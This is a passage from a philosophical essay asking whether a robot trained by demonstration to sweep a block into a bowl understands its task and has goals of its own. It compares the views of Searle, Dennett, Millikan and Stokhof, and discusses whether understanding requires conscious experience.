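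Putting the demonstration in the robot's input might give the robot a standard of success. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that worked examples in a prompt can do this for as long as they remain there. They base this on research which found that learning from a prompt can work much like a brief round of training. If they are right, a robot that watches someone sweep could, for the next thirty seconds, have the goal of getting the block into the bowl, and then lose that goal. The suggestion is less convincing if the demonstration only picks out a task that the robot already knows.

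Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the connection between a representation and things in the world is what matters, but argues that this account leaves the problem unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such a connection achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that such a connection may be an important step towards understanding but is probably not sufficient for it.

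An older objection concerns the role of history. Suppose lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to produce an exact copy of the robot. The copy would sweep just as well, but on a teleological theory none of its states would be *for* anything, because nothing had trained it. Defenders of such theories generally accept this. It seems a serious drawback if we want to know what the robot in front of us can grasp, but a less serious one if we want to know whether a dropped block is its mistake.

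### Whose goal is it?

The table compares what each view implies about the task the robot was taught and about its unrequested sorting of blocks by colour.

| View | Is getting the block into the bowl the robot's goal? | Is sorting by colour its goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No, it belongs to the people who built or use the robot | No, and it isn't anyone else's either |
| Enactivism | No, because nothing is good or bad for the robot | No, for the same reason |
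| Dennett | Yes, as far as assuming this goal predicts what the robot does | Yes, if it sorts the blocks again after someone mixes them up |
| Millikan | Yes, if training kept the relevant states because they led to this result | Possibly, if pretraining favoured states that lead to tidying |

The demonstrators were probably sweeping only to make recordings, and the developer wanted a robot that customers would buy. A person who hands the robot a dustpan may just want to see what happens. The robot got its goal from some of these people, but the goal could still be the robot's own now. Employees get many of their goals from employers, and children get theirs from parents, and those goals become their own.

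An example from Dennett makes ownership look less important. An American drinks machine that accepts quarters will also accept Panama's quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight. Accepting one would be an error in the United States, but if the machine is moved to Panama, that is what its owner there uses it for. Likewise, a shop that sells second-hand toy bricks might buy the sweeping robot because it sorts by colour, and the quirk would become its function. Searle would take this as proof that the purposes were always ours. Dennett thought that people's purposes depend on evolution in much the same way as the machine's depend on its owner.

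Calling a goal the robot's "own" can mean that the goal guides what the robot does, or that the robot would be worse off if it failed to achieve the goal. A robot could have its own goals in the first sense, and experiments can test for them. Nothing that robots have done with brushes or dustpans suggests that they have goals of their own in the second sense.

### Does understanding have to feel like something?

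Searle later said his conclusion was about consciousness as well as meaning. Harnad also came to think that a robot with perfectly grounded symbols would lack the *feeling* of understanding. Most people know this feeling from the moment when a puzzle suddenly makes sense.

However, what people feel they understand can differ from what they do understand. People often feel sure they have understood something and then find they can't do an exercise on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a stranger, imagined case. Someone hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers 12, but she consciously seemed to hear and understand a question about 10 and 14. Her answer suggests that she understood the question she was asked.

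Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. If understanding requires experience, a zombie would understand nothing, and no test of its behaviour could reveal this. The requirement could still be correct, because something can be real but impossible to detect from outside, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to let a robot clear the table.

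Experience may matter more for some tasks than for others. Someone who has never felt sad probably couldn't fully grasp why a friend needs comforting, but sweeping a block into a bowl doesn't seem to depend on any particular feeling.

The other conceptions define understanding functionally, by what a system can do or by how its parts guide what it does, and none of them mentions experience. A robot could therefore infer the right goal, generalise to new tools, represent the task well and have real know-how without feeling anything. A newborn baby can't do any of this with a brush, but it presumably feels a good deal. Saying that the robot understood its demonstration in a functional sense therefore makes no claim about whether it is sentient, and the dustpan video is not evidence either way.

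### A concept that travels

It may be a mistake to look for the right standard among so many. In *On Travelling Concepts*, the philosopher Martin Stokhof (2025) proposes that understanding is a "travelling concept", which people recognise as the same across many practices although its content changes a little from one to the next. We might say that a high school pupil understands calculus well but not say this of a professor who knew the same amount, and neither use of the word is the primary one.

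Stokhof, who draws on Wittgenstein, treats understanding as an ability connected to others, including responding, deciding and caring. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill. He denies that it understands, because it can't tell that the reminder is then inappropriate. His standard resembles Haugeland's, but it treats caring as one of several relevant abilities, none of which is decisive on its own.

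When people apply the word "understand" to a new kind of thing, it tends to keep features from its old uses. Human understanding is always connected with bodily action, but a chatbot has no body. If we insist that the chatbot understands language, Stokhof thinks, we have "forked" the concept into two. A robot that acts as well as talks might reunite them, but he doubts that this would happen automatically, since a robot may do the same thing as we do in a very different way, and the difference sometimes matters. Making a restaurant reservation is much the same whoever does it, but comforting a friend by text message isn't obviously the same as a silent embrace.

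In his view, the matter ultimately depends on whether people accept machines as participants in practices they care about. If they do, the concept will change somewhat to fit the machines. People who apply it to a robot will then be partly discovering something about the robot and partly deciding what the word means.

Two people might agree about everything the robot does, how its network works and whether it feels anything, and still argue about whether it really understands. In that case, there may be no fact left for them to disagree about. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that people who disagree about whether AI understands often differ less over the evidence than over what understanding requires.

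But few people who argue about robots agree on that much. They disagree about whether the robot would follow the bowl if someone moved it and whether it feels anything, and deciding how to use a word will not answer those questions. Stokhof himself denies that every use of a concept is acceptable, because a use has to serve some purpose. One purpose of saying that a worker understands her job is to let others know what they can leave to her. People who are told that a robot understands its task may well expect it to leave the bowl alone when somebody's breakfast is in it, and they could be wrong however the word is used.
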